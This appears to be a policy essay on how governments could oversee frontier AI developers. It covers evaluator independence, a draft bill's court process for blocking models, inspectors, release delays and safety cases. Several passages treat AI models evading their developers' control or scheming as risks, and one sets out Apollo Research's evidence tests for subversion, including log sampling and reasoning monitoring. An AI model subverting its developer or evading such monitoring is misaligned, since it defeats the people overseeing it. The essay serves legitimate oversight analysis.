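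Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for a similar rule and would also bar AI companies from owning or governing their evaluators, or having other significant business with them. These rules would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but evaluators would still want another contract. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a damaging report raises its chance of losing next year's work from 10% to 60%, the report costs it an expected $1 million in revenue, even though no payment depended on the findings.

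The clearinghouse would remove most of this pressure by choosing the auditor itself. Industry fees would pay for the system, but joining would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory, as it is for nuclear plants.

The Federation of American Scientists favours private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court rulings. *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of agencies. Private auditors are harder for a president to dismiss, but a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still steer friendly auditors towards favoured companies. Picking qualified auditors at random would make this harder.

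OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. The company says the agreements meet its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can at least publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will know what it could not examine.

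A government staff should publish more than that. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the missing parts matter to their conclusions. The law should also require the staff to send the full report to Congress and the executive branch on the same day. Otherwise the White House could keep findings to itself, as it has reportedly done with CAISI's.

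### Who can stop a model

Anthropic's draft would make it hard for the government to act on what evaluators found. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court.

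Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of releasing the model. The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

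Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved after the government made it withdraw two models in June. But a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the two sides' experts, and the developer's experts know the model best. The court would then depend on the developer for information, which is the problem the analysts were supposed to reduce.

After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the draft's language on state laws. Amodei's November outline went further and would let the government block both releases and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

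A short hold would let the government act quickly while preserving a judge's protection. The government could stop a model for 21 days by publishing a summary of the staff's findings, but would need a court's approval to continue. If the delay cost the developer $10 million a day, a full hold would cost $210 million. That cost would be justified to prevent a $5 billion disaster if the chance of the disaster were above about 4%. A court that demanded proof of imminent harm would probably require a much higher probability.

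Congress may not be able to pass any of this soon. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto AI regulation from the new Democratic Congress. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

### Leaks and delays

Developers worry that inspectors will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors working on site will see more sensitive material than remote testers do, sometimes by accident. But the company can keep the weights and logs on its own machines, supervise the inspectors and limit what they take away. The government can vet the inspectors and make them wait before joining a competitor.

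Securing the government's own computers is harder. A staff that knew the weak points of six developers would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and an intruder has already read some of the CBO's emails. Keeping detailed evidence at each company would limit the damage from a single break-in, but it would also make companies harder to compare, so the staff would still need to hold some test results centrally.

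Testing can also delay a model's release. If four weeks of tests begin when the model is finished, the delay is four weeks, but it falls to one if resident inspectors can do three weeks of that work during training. CAISSI put the Chinese models it tested in 2026 about six to eight months behind American ones, so a single delay of either length would use up only a small part of the lead. Delays before internal use could add up, however, because the company could not use the new model to help build the next one. Amodei would protect the American lead mainly by tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

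Delaying a safety improvement can also do harm. If a new version repairs a dangerous fault in a model already on sale, four weeks of testing keeps the faulty version in use for four more weeks. The law should let the staff approve such repairs within days and finish the tests afterwards.

### Staff from the industry

Like AISI, the staff would have to hire from the companies it examines. Higher pay would keep these people longer, and rules on their next jobs would reduce the risk that the staff favors those companies.

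CAISI may find it hard to offer competitive pay within the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, a type of organisation that works for the government but can recruit more competitively. Such a laboratory could run the tests while government inspectors kept the legal powers. Its independence would depend on its contract, which officials could threaten not to renew.

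A paid waiting period would make staff less tempted to please a future employer. If 15 of the 90 staff left each year and the government paid each of them $250,000 to stay out of the industry for six months, it would cost $3.75 million a year, about a tenth of the basic budget. Some temptation would remain, because somebody who expected to earn millions at a developer could easily wait six months. The staff would still need to rotate inspectors between companies and have colleagues repeat important tests.

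### Trusting the staff instead of the developer

A minister who cannot judge a developer's report may be equally unable to judge one from the staff. Hiring analysts shifts some of the minister's dependence from the developer to the analysts, who could be wrong, lazy or too fond of their own methods. But the analysts would not earn more when a model was released, and the minister could replace them or ask someone else to repeat their work.

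Using several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each team misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. Two independent teams would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if 10% of faults are invisible to every team because they all use similar tests, and each team still misses 20% overall, both would miss about 11%. This supports the AI Evaluator Forum's request that companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

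The overseer can also test its own staff by asking an outside laboratory to hide faults in some models and counting how many the staff finds. If the staff found only 12 of 20, a clean report from them would not be strong evidence that a model was free of faults. The test would measure only part of the staff's skill, because they might do worse on faults that nobody had thought to plant.

### Making developers prove safety

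Governments could avoid much of this work by making developers prove that a model is safe, as drug companies must do for a new medicine. The developer knows its model best and would pay for the research. Without that proof, it could not release the model, even if no one had shown the model to be dangerous.

Somebody has to judge the evidence a developer offers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues building more capable models: (1) training did not reward the model for subverting its developer; (2) strong tests found no tendency to do so; (3) the model never attempted it while working inside the company; and (4) somebody would have noticed if the model had reasoned about doing so. Outsiders cannot check the first claim without training records, or the third without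 the company's logs.

A developer also decides which evidence to present. Amodei conceded in September that, in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Some of these claims can't be fully proven. Suppose inspectors check a random sample of 10,000 tasks that a model did inside the company and find no attempt at subversion. By a common statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model did 10 million tasks that year, it could still have made up to about 3,000 attempts. The bound would be weaker if the inspectors sometimes failed to recognise an attempt. A law that required certainty would block every model, so the overseer would have to decide how much risk to accept.

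The two approaches work better together. The developer would write the case for safety, and the staff would check the evidence and look for what the developer left out. This could save the staff time, because it would not have to investigate every possible danger from scratch. But if the staff checked only the developer's claims, the developer would again be choosing what the overseer learned, so the staff would also need time for tests the developer had not suggested.
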